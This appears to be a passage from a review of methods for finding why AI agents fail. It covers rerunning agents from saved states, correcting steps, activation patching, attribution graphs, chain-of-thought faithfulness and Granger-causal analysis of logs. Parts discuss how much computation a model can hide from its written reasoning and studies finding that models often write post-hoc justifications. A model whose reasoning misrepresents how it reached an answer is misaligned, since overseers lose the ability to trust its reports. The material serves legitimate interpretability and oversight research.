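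Shapley values divide the 0.91 without counting anything twice. Start with both steps redrawn, and then return them to their actual values one at a time. If the wrong recipient comes first, it raises the chance of a leak from 0.09 to 0.3, which is a contribution of 0.21. If it comes second, it raises the chance from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.7. The average is

(0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455.

The attachment gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91.

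Subtracting successive chances of success, as in the refund example, would give 0.21 to whichever step came first in the run and 0.7 to the other. These shares would also add up to 0.91, but they would depend on the order of the steps, which has no effect on the outcome. The Shapley calculation avoids this by averaging over both orders.

Shah tested this calculation on a synthetic model with the same probabilities and got shares of 0.44 and 0.45, with a total of 0.909. The only other test against a known answer used a three-step model in which the middle step decided the outcome, and the point-of-commitment rule selected that step. The two tests show that the methods compute what they should in very small models, but not how well they work on real agents with dozens of steps.

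In longer runs, an investigator can again test only a sample of the combinations, and some combinations make little sense. For example, if the investigator holds "pays the wrong amount" fixed and redraws the choice of policy, the agent may read the current policy and then pay according to the outdated one.

### Where real coding runs were lost

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted real agents from points throughout their failed runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software for agents to fix. The main agent, which used an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. Shen and colleagues chose failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, because one can learn little from redrawing when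 an agent always fails.

One study estimated the agent's chance of success at many points in each of 47 failed runs by continuing the run from those points, using an average of 331 continuations per run. It defined the decisive step as the step with the largest drop in that chance. It also defined a point of no return, after which the chance stays below 15% with a stated level of confidence. This is close to Shah's point of commitment, but because the threshold is fixed, a tiny chance of rescue doesn't move the point of no return.

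In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. In one run, the decisive step was a file search at step 6, when the agent began looking at the wrong part of the program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, compared with none of 32 after it. The search changed nothing in the code and would have looked harmless in a transcript.

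In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for even half of the lost chance of success. Shen and colleagues call this "erosion", as opposed to a "cliff". Looking for a single cause of such a failure can be misleading, because several steps each made success somewhat less likely.

The researchers then had four judges from OpenAI, including GPT-6 Astra, mark the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers matched the decisive step. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers' own method is imprecise. When they simulated repeating their measurements, they got the same decisive step just 28% of the time.

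Measuring the drop in the agent's chance of success at the labelled steps gives better evidence. At 64 of 95 such steps, the measured chance did not fall. Some estimates used as few as 16 continuations on each side of the step, so they will have missed some small drops, but only 4 steps showed a drop of 0.2 or more. The results were similar for a second, weaker agent. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 also often marked steps where the chance did not fall.

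Shen and colleagues conclude that judges tend to mark places where a mistake becomes visible or steps that don't lower the agent's chance of success. Their experiment can't rule out another explanation. If the agent nearly always makes a certain mistake from a given point, its chance of success is about the same just before the mistake as just after it. The judge could then be right that correcting the mistake would have saved the run, even though sampling that step again would not.

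The measured chances of success are still more useful than the labels for deciding when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues calculated that abandoning a failing run at the first point where a fresh start was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing would have raised the expected success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a judge had marked a mistake would have lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest judges also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

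The comparison favours the measured chances because it assumes that a system using them would never abandon a run that would have succeeded. But 39% of 240 new runs started from the recommended points succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

Redrawing a step tests whether the agent might have acted differently, so it can't reveal a mistake the agent always makes. To find such a mistake, an investigator can replace the step with a better one and check whether that would have been enough to save the run. In the refund example, redrawing step 4 never helps because the agent still has the wrong policy, but replacing it with a payment of the right amount does. The latest step at which the run could be saved therefore depends on which test the investigator uses.

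*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest three small corrections for each step of a failed run. A step counts as causally responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. The method keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words. Across four sets of tasks, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

Bonagiri and colleagues could run the corrected steps only on the programming tasks, which account for 201 of these repairs. For the other 354, which involve mathematics, web search and medical questions, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, so those repairs depend on the accuracy of its predictions.

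Counting the best of three attempts can also make useless corrections look effective. If an agent would succeed 28% of the time from a certain step without correction, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 63% of the time. *ReplayRCA* guards against this by comparing corrections with the agent's original action.

The *ReplayRCA* tests used 62 failures that agents made repeatedly in a simulated back office of an online shop. Each of 13 recent models read the transcripts and proposed one replacement action per run. Grok 4.7's corrections raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points. The difference between any two models was too small to be statistically reliable. For 5 of the failures, no model's correction worked in any rerun.

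One run had 44 steps and ended without the right email to the customer. The models proposed corrections at three different steps, with these results:

| Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (nine models) | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
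| Step 42: pay a different refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Another model looked up a different order at step 34, and only 1 of 5 reruns succeeded. The same run could be repaired at either of two steps, nine apart, but the repair also required the right action. A benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of the successful diagnoses wrong. Across all the failures, the models that agreed most with the others about the step were not reliably the best at repairing the run.

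Whether a correction works also depends on which model continues the run. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) examines what goes wrong when the rerun uses a different model from the deployed one. A stronger model might recover from a point where the original agent was certain to fail, making a useless repair look effective.

### When an exact copy gives a different run

All these experiments assume that the investigator has restored the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. In a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, they replaced the language model with a fixed script so that only the environment could vary. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored copies of each and compared what happened next. A cryptographic fingerprint confirmed that the saved data were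 identical.

| Comparison | States that differed when 5% of tool calls failed | States that differed when 20% failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy and original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy and original run, after also restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

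Programs usually get their random numbers from a long sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. The original run had already used part of this sequence when Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved its state. The saved data did not include the run's position in the sequence, so every copy started from the beginning. The copies therefore matched one another but had different tool failures from the original.

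Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem. Comparing only the final results would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so the results were the same in every case. The test involved no language model, so it doesn't show how often such differences would change a real agent's decisions.

Saved files can also fail to restore a state. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a database from a file, but the program kept using an old copy in memory. No error message appeared, and they found the problem only by checking the restored data.

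The missing position in the random sequence matters for claims about one particular run, because testing them requires an exact replay, with the same tool failures at the same moments. Estimating how often the agent would have failed requires only the same distribution of outcomes, so reruns can start elsewhere in the sequence, provided that each uses different random numbers. Five reruns with the same seed and no other source of randomness would be identical, so they would count as one observation.

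### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that a claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should come with evidence from a rerun. The investigator should restore a moment in the run, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. Alternatively, the claim can rely on a method that someone has already checked against such reruns. They suggest four kinds of change:

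- correcting an earlier error
- presenting the same text as coming from a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself
- replacing the history with harmless text of the same length
- inserting an error that was not there before

The investigator should also report how well an unedited rerun matches the original. For a claim about one particular run, this is the share of reruns that match it exactly. If the claim is about probabilities, the investigator should show that the outcomes of restored and original runs differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such figure reported for any of the rerun methods they reviewed, including Shah's and CausalFlow.

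Shen and colleagues met part of this standard. They repeated every recorded command, compared each result with the original, and excluded a run if anything differed, which left 70 of 94 runs. The rest printed values that changed each time, so the findings apply only to repeatable runs. For five runs, they also checked that continuations from the beginning succeeded about as often as the original attempts, but a check this small could detect only large differences.

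Editing an agent's transcript does not undo its actions. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, an investigator can remove the deletion from the transcript and rerun the later steps, but the file will still be missing. The rerun measures only the effect of reading about the deletion, a kind of direct effect. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the deletion.

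### Hosted models and real tools

Many agents use a language model hosted by another company, and their runs may be impossible to replay exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and the answers differed in all four pairs they could compare. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave the same answer. The hosted test was very small, and the service may have ignored the seed.

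Reruns can differ even without deliberate randomness. At a setting called temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely next piece of text, but Shah points out that hosted models can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in the result can change one word, which may affect everything the agent does afterwards. An investigator using a hosted model may therefore have to compare many changed reruns with many unchanged ones instead of reproducing the original run exactly.

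Rerunning an agent to find the faulty step is harder when its tools affect the outside world. The search can take hundreds of reruns, and an investigator can't issue a real refund in each one or unsend an email before the next. Shah leaves such tools out and uses simulated ones in the demonstrations. *ReplayRCA* includes refunds, cancellations and emails, but only in a simulated shop.

When an investigator changes one step and reruns the agent, logged results can stand in for the real tools as long as the agent repeats its original actions. If the change leads the agent to search for a different order or send a different email, the log won't contain the result. The investigator then needs a working copy or a simulation of the tool, and an error in the simulation could change which step appears to have caused the failure.

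## How does earlier text reach a language model's later output?

The reruns in the previous section treated the language model as a black box that reads everything so far and chooses the next action. Someone with access to the model's internal values can study how a word near the start of the text affected a word near the end. The influence may have passed through the model's internal computation or through text the model wrote in between.

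### Layer order and token order

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each token in a series of layers, usually dozens. Each layer gives every token a new state, which is a long list of numbers. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The model uses a token's state from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

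A state can therefore depend only on states in lower layers, at the same token or earlier ones. For a three-layer model given a three-token prompt, the table shows how the other states relate to the state at layer 2 of token 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | No influence either way | Can depend on the chosen state | Can depend on the chosen state |
| Layer 2 | No influence either way | The chosen state | No influence either way |
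| Layer 1 | Can influence the chosen state | Can influence the chosen state | No influence either way |

Token 1 comes before token 2 in the text, but its states at layers 2 and 3 can't influence the chosen state. In Lamport's terms, both are concurrent with the chosen state, regardless of the order in which the computer calculates them.

If the model wrote token 3 itself, the chosen state also influences layer 1 at token 3. It influences layer 3 at token 2, which influences the choice of token 3, which determines the state at layer 1 of token 3. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that hidden influence in a standard transformer can only go "up" through the layers or "right" along the text. It can get back to the first layer only through a written token.

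This limits how many dependent steps a model can perform without writing anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the longest hidden chain in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models has at most 4,490 basic operations in the smallest version they studied and 11,662 in the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

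Some newer designs add hidden routes. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) feeds the last layer's state at one token into the input for the next, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes another way to pass deep results at one token to shallow layers at the next. In such a model, the bottom right cell of the table would be wrong even if the model had not written token 3. In other designs, the hidden depth depends on what counts as readable. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a model that repeatedly revises a block of text has 28.6 times the hidden depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret what it passes from one revision to the next, and 1.1 times if they can.

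### Copying a state from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether the output depended on what a particular state contained. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model handles the location of a landmark, and has two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the first prompt, which the model completes with "Paris", and save the state at every layer and token.
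2. Run the second prompt, which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one state, at one layer and one token, with the saved state from the first run. Let the model recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A common measure is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If "Paris" leads by 4 points in the first run, "Rome" leads by 4 in the second, and "Paris" leads by 2 after the patch, the patch restored 6 of the 8 points lost between the first run and the second, or 75%.

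Repeating the patch at every layer and token shows at which layers information moves from one token to later ones. Patching the landmark's name in an early layer may well restore "Paris", but patching it in the last layer can't, because no later token's computation uses that layer's state. The attention heads must have carried the information to a later token somewhere between those layers.

In 2022, researchers used a method called causal tracing to look for the places where GPT models recall facts, as described in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found almost no connection between the places that tracing identifies and the places where editing a fact works best. A state can therefore carry a fact in one run without being a good place to change what the model will say in others. After accounting for which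 layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different choices of second prompt and measure could lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model were important. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch can also create internal states unlike any the model normally produces. These states raise the same problem as impossible inputs, but inside the network.

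*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses a less obvious weakness of patching one place at a time. Suppose component A feeds a later component B, which copies A's value. Both are normally 1, and a patch can set either to 0. The table compares two possible mechanisms.

| Experiment | A | B | Output if it is A + B | Output if it is A + A × B |
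|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its normal value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three experiments can't distinguish the two mechanisms. B contributes 1 to the normal output under both, but if A changes, B still contributes 1 under the first mechanism and nothing under the second. A researcher who reuses the figure of 1 in a larger explanation is therefore assuming that B's contribution stays the same when A changes, which no single patch has tested.

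Kadu and colleagues ran the missing experiments on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of the later, name-copying head by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so in this circuit the effect measured with a single patch stayed nearly the same. They call the result exploratory because they could not determine how it compares with control heads.

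### Attribution graphs

A large model has too many states for anyone to patch them all and work out how they fit together. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which map at once many of the routes from a prompt to one output token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's MLPs. This substitute consists of features, which are units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or basketball.

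The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the features active at a particular layer and token, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. An edge measures how strongly one node pushes another up or down:

edge = activity of the source × strength of the connection.

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. They come only from lower layers, at the same token or earlier ones. Freezing the attention patterns, so that each head reads from the same tokens as in the original run, makes the sums exact.

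*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

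The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test an edge, the researchers change the source feature inside the real model and see whether the target feature changes as predicted. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

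Another experiment tested when an influence takes effect. Haiku was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The model had apparently chosen a rhyme in advance, although the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

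Some of the agreement between the graph and the test results is automatic, because the researchers hold the altered values in place up to a chosen layer during a test, and features below that layer must then respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence because this artefact doesn't affect them.

The graphs leave a lot unexplained:

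- Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes.
- The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model, running without corrections, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was very confident.
- In one representative graph from that model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features. The rest began at error nodes, whose causes are unknown.
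- The substitute predicts the effects of a change fairly well one layer later but much less well many layers later.

A graph built with frozen attention patterns also can't show why the model attended to a particular earlier token. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting each head's attention into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the token it attends to. The important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could read at "Sally", Haiku suggested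 common aunt names instead.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that also take images, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses them to isolate the differences between a base model and its reasoning version.

### When another head takes over

Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of Haiku's attention heads to get these effects. They suspect they needed that many because of a "hydra" effect, in which a head in a later layer starts attending when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

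This is preemption inside the network, and the later head is the backup, like Billy. Suppose head 1 copies a name, and head 2, in a higher layer, copies it only if head 1 has not. Removing head 1 doesn't change the output, because head 2 copies the name instead, so head 1 fails the but-for test. But if a researcher removes head 1 while holding head 2 at its actual, inactive value, the name disappears from the output. Head 1 is therefore an actual cause by Halpern's definition, with head 2's inactivity as the contingency. Layer order matters because a backup can react to a missing signal only if it comes later in the computation.

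Whether to freeze the backups depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour should leave them unfrozen, because they will not be frozen when people use the model. Someone explaining a single output should freeze them. Experiments on attribution graphs freeze all attention by default, so they can attribute part of an output to a head even when removing that head from the working model would not change that output.

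### Redrawing a sentence of reasoning

An attribution graph covers the choice of one token. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each token becomes input for all the later ones. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore study whole sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 10 mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

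One study measured a sentence's importance by having the model continue the text 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. Many replacements were paraphrases, so the study counted only those whose meaning differed enough from the original. The sentence's counterfactual importance is the distance between the two distributions of final answers. Both sets of continuations redraw everything after the sentence, so this comparison avoids the problem from the previous section, where redrawing a harmless early step seemed to rescue a failed run.

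An older method of measuring how much each sentence matters interrupts the model after the sentence and makes it answer immediately. A newer method removes the sentence and lets the model continue. Calculations mattered most when the model had to answer at once, but plans and expressions of doubt mattered most when it could continue. Once a model has planned a calculation, it will usually carry it out, so removing one line of arithmetic only makes the model write it again.

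In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking the leading zero. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. The conversion led to the right answer, 19. The older method missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet calculated the result at that point.

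Counterfactual importance measures a sentence's total effect, including the effect of everything it leads the model to write later. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues left the text unchanged, blocked all later attention to one sentence, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures of influence between sentences were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because they measure different effects, and blocking attention also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

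The text can also contain backups. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers replace a sentence, the same idea often returns a few sentences later. The paper counts how many times they must remove an idea before it stops returning. It also proposes a stricter measure of importance based only on continuations in which the idea never returns, which resembles holding a backup inactive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) likewise reports that changing a single step revealed little, and attributes this to redundancy, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure doesn't fully account for conclusions that any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce.

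Reading the text is a poor substitute for these experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives examples of self-checking sentences that look equally important but are not. The study found that consequential steps are relatively rare and that a language model acting as a judge couldn't identify them precisely.

### Did the reasoning cause the answer?

A model's written reasoning may not have produced its answer, even though the reasoning comes first in the text. The model may have reached the answer before writing and then written a justification for it. It is easy to confuse whether the answer was already fixed when the model began to write with whether the model needed the text to compute it. The answer was fixed if the model would have reached it whichever way the text continued.

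| Problem | Does the model reach the same answer every time it redraws its reasoning? | Can it give that answer without writing anything? |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known capital city | Yes | Yes |
| A long multiplication that it always gets right on paper | Yes | No |
| The base-16 problem | No | No |

In the multiplication example, resampling any sentence leaves the answer the same, so every sentence has a counterfactual importance of zero. But the model could not have found the product without the written steps. Counterfactual importance therefore doesn't measure whether the model needed the text. To test that, researchers have to remove or change the text and prevent the model from writing it again.

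*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two such tests on questions the models had answered correctly. The researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis in one test and inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer in the other. If the answer stayed the same in both tests, it probably didn't depend on the chain of thought. The researchers concluded that the models often reasoned post hoc on these tasks.

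Changing only one reasoning step can underestimate that step's role, because the original numbers may still appear elsewhere in the text. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) therefore tests a step twice by slightly altering its numbers, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. It calls a step "true thinking" if the model uses it to reach the answer and "decorative" if the step has little effect.

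Often only part of a model's earlier reasoning affects its final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked how likely several families of reasoning models were to give each answer after every step. The models typically went from changeable guesses to one stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before they stopped writing. The steps after that point did not change the probability of the final answer. Stopping the models at that point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

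The reasoning before the boundary may still have been necessary. Even the later steps may have been useful, because a check that found no errors and left the answer unchanged might have corrected a wrong answer if there had been one. Showing that the check is useless in general would require testing it after steps that contain errors.

Theory gives a firmer answer for some tasks. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers replacing a model's finished chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the chain said. The model then has only a small, fixed number of passes through its layers to find the answer. The paper proves that, however the model was trained, its accuracy then can't exceed the best that any transformer could achieve on the task under that limit. If each step of a task needs the result of the previous one, as in following a long chain of references, a model that succeeds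 must have relied on the content of its text.

Experiments that alter a model's reasoning can disturb the model in unintended ways. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models represent their own reasoning differently from a paraphrase with the same meaning. If the answer changes after the reasoning is rewritten, the cause may therefore be the unfamiliar style rather than the altered content. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning is a useful control.

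Models need to write out their reasoning for a shrinking share of problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out any reasoning, and estimates that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people probably 15 to 40 minutes. From data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. A finding that a 14-billion-parameter model needed its written steps for a problem therefore doesn't show that Astra needs them too.

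Even if a model could have answered without the earlier text, it may have used the text when it was there. Deleting the text can miss this, because the model can then work out the answer without writing out its steps. Inserting an error into the text is a better test. If the model answers correctly with the text removed but repeats the inserted error, it was relying on the text even though it didn't need it.

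## What can logs alone show when the system cannot be rerun?

Investigators need a working copy of a model to insert an error into its text or resample one of its steps. But the provider may have retired the model, or the decision may have depended on traffic, prices or people that nobody can restore to their earlier state. Investigators then have only the logs, and they usually look for causes by testing which recorded signals help forecast others.

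### Forecasting as a test of causation

The economist Clive Granger made this idea precise in 1969. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, describe the basic version, which compares two ways of forecasting a signal Y. One uses only Y's own last Q values, and the other adds the last Q values of a signal X:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_Q Y(t−Q) + error,

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_Q Y(t−Q) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_Q X(t−Q) + error.

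The analyst fits both equations to the log. If the second equation's errors are smaller than the first's by more than chance would explain, X Granger-causes Y. The full definition also requires that the second equation still predict better when both include the past values of every other recorded signal. For example, a falling barometer Granger-causes storms in a log that omits air pressure, but not in one that includes it.

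Transfer entropy replaces the size of the forecast error with uncertainty, measured in bits:

transfer entropy = uncertainty about the next Y given Y's past − uncertainty given the pasts of both Y and X.

Transfer entropy can detect relationships that a linear forecast misses. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and Y is the square of the previous X. High and low values of X both give Y = 1, so including X doesn't improve a linear forecast of Y. But the previous X determines Y exactly, so the transfer entropy equals the full uncertainty in Y, which is 0.92 bits.

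Some methods look for sequences of events instead of links between signals. Bruto da Costa and Dasgupta (2019), in *Learning Temporal Causal Sequence Relationships from Real-Time Time-Series*, convert recorded measurements into conditions that are true or false at each moment, and search for timed sequences of these conditions that precede an outcome. One example is a car crash 7 to 8 seconds after the leading car braked sharply while two cars were 6 metres apart and their relative speed was 70 km/h. Their program ranks rules by how often they apply and how well they correlate with the outcome. The rules include the delays that a plain list of events leaves out, but a rule can rank highly even if its conditions predict the outcome without causing it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm.

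### Removing links that other signals explain

When a log has many signals, testing them in pairs produces links between signals that are related only indirectly. Constraint-based methods start with every possible link and remove those that the other signals account for. PCMCI is the best-known method of this kind for time series.

Suppose a web service logs its queue length, response delay and timeouts. Long queues cause delays one minute later, and delays cause timeouts a minute after that, so queue length predicts timeouts two minutes ahead. But among moments with the same delay, the earlier queue length doesn't help predict timeouts, so PCMCI removes the link between queue length and timeouts.

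PCMCI first makes a shortlist of possible causes for each signal from earlier values up to a maximum lag. It then tests each possible link again, controlling for the other possible causes of the effect and the possible causes of the cause itself. Controlling for the cause's own causes is necessary because most series resemble their own recent past, so two unrelated signals that both drift slowly can look connected.

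The results depend on three assumptions:

- The log includes every common cause of two recorded signals. Researchers call this causal sufficiency.
- Signals that are causally connected are also statistically related, which is called faithfulness.
- The mechanism stays the same throughout the log. The signals themselves may still drift or grow.

Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula, which applies to a server with a fan. If each extra unit of computing load heats the server by 2 degrees but also speeds up the fan enough to cool it by 2 degrees, load and temperature are unrelated in the log, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that load doesn't affect temperature.

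Analysts can partly test whether a mechanism is stable, but as Butler and colleagues emphasise, no test can show that a log includes every common cause.

### The signal nobody logged

A small example shows how much damage one missing signal can do. Let Z be an unrecorded signal that takes a new random value at every step, with variance 1. It reaches X after one step and Y after two:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise,

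Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise.

Each noise term has variance 0.25 and is independent of everything else. Y's own past doesn't help to forecast Y, so the error variance without X is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. But X(t−1) is a noisy copy of Z(t−2), the value about to reach Y. Knowing X(t−1) reduces the variance of Z(t−2) from 1 to 0.2, so the error variance for Y falls to 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

Setting X to another value would not change Y, because Y's equation doesn't contain X. X still looks like a strong one-way influence on Y, because past X removes 64% of the error variance in forecasting Y, while past Y doesn't help forecast X. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) describes the same structure with delays of two and four steps.

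A longer log would not help. Suppose Z and the noise are normally distributed, and compare this system with one in which X does cause Y, with Y(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + noise of variance 0.45.

| | Hidden driver | Direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X and of Y | 1.25 each | 1.25 each |
| Error variance for Y, using past X | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average next Y when X happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average next Y when someone sets X to 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

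The two systems produce logs with exactly the same statistics and differ only under intervention.

In an opaque system, Z can be an unlogged internal state. Suppose a delivery robot internally estimates its risk of collision. When the estimate rises, the robot turns on a warning light and, one step later, slows down. If the log records the light and the speed but not the estimate, the light Granger-causes the slowing, even though the robot would still slow down with the light disconnected. Likewise, a language model's written reasoning may predict its answer only because an earlier internal state caused both.

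If the log recorded Z, the problem would disappear. Z alone forecasts Y with an error variance of 0.25, and adding X doesn't improve the forecast.

Some methods allow for unrecorded causes. LPCMCI, an extension of PCMCI, can draw a two-headed arrow between signals to show that they share such a cause. According to Butler and colleagues, the arrow shows only that the cause exists and roughly when it acts, not what it is. LPCMCI also needs much more computation than PCMCI. With only X and Y in the log, even LPCMCI could not distinguish the two systems in the table, because their data are the same.

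### When the log is too coarse

An effect can also be hard to detect when it is logged in the same time step as its cause. The alarm monitor from earlier sections adds each minute's reading to its state within that minute. If the readings are independent of one another, past readings don't improve a forecast that already uses the last state. The readings therefore don't Granger-cause the state, even though nothing else drives it. Analysts can add the current reading to the forecast, but then they can't use the order of events to tell which signal is the cause.

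Slow sampling creates the same problem in systems whose effects do take time. Suppose a sensor fault lasts several minutes, and a controller switches to a backup two seconds after the fault begins. In a log with one snapshot per minute, nearly every record shows either both the fault and the backup or neither, so the two appear to start at the same time.

Sampling can also hide the middle of a chain. Suppose A takes a new random value every second and affects B one second later, and B affects C one second after that. If the log records only every other value, A still predicts C two seconds ahead, but the recorded values of B are unrelated to those of A and C. This is because the values of B that carried the influence fell between records. An investigator would conclude that A acts on C directly and that B does nothing. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological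 processes* (2016) cites many earlier studies of such distortions, including apparent links that don't exist.

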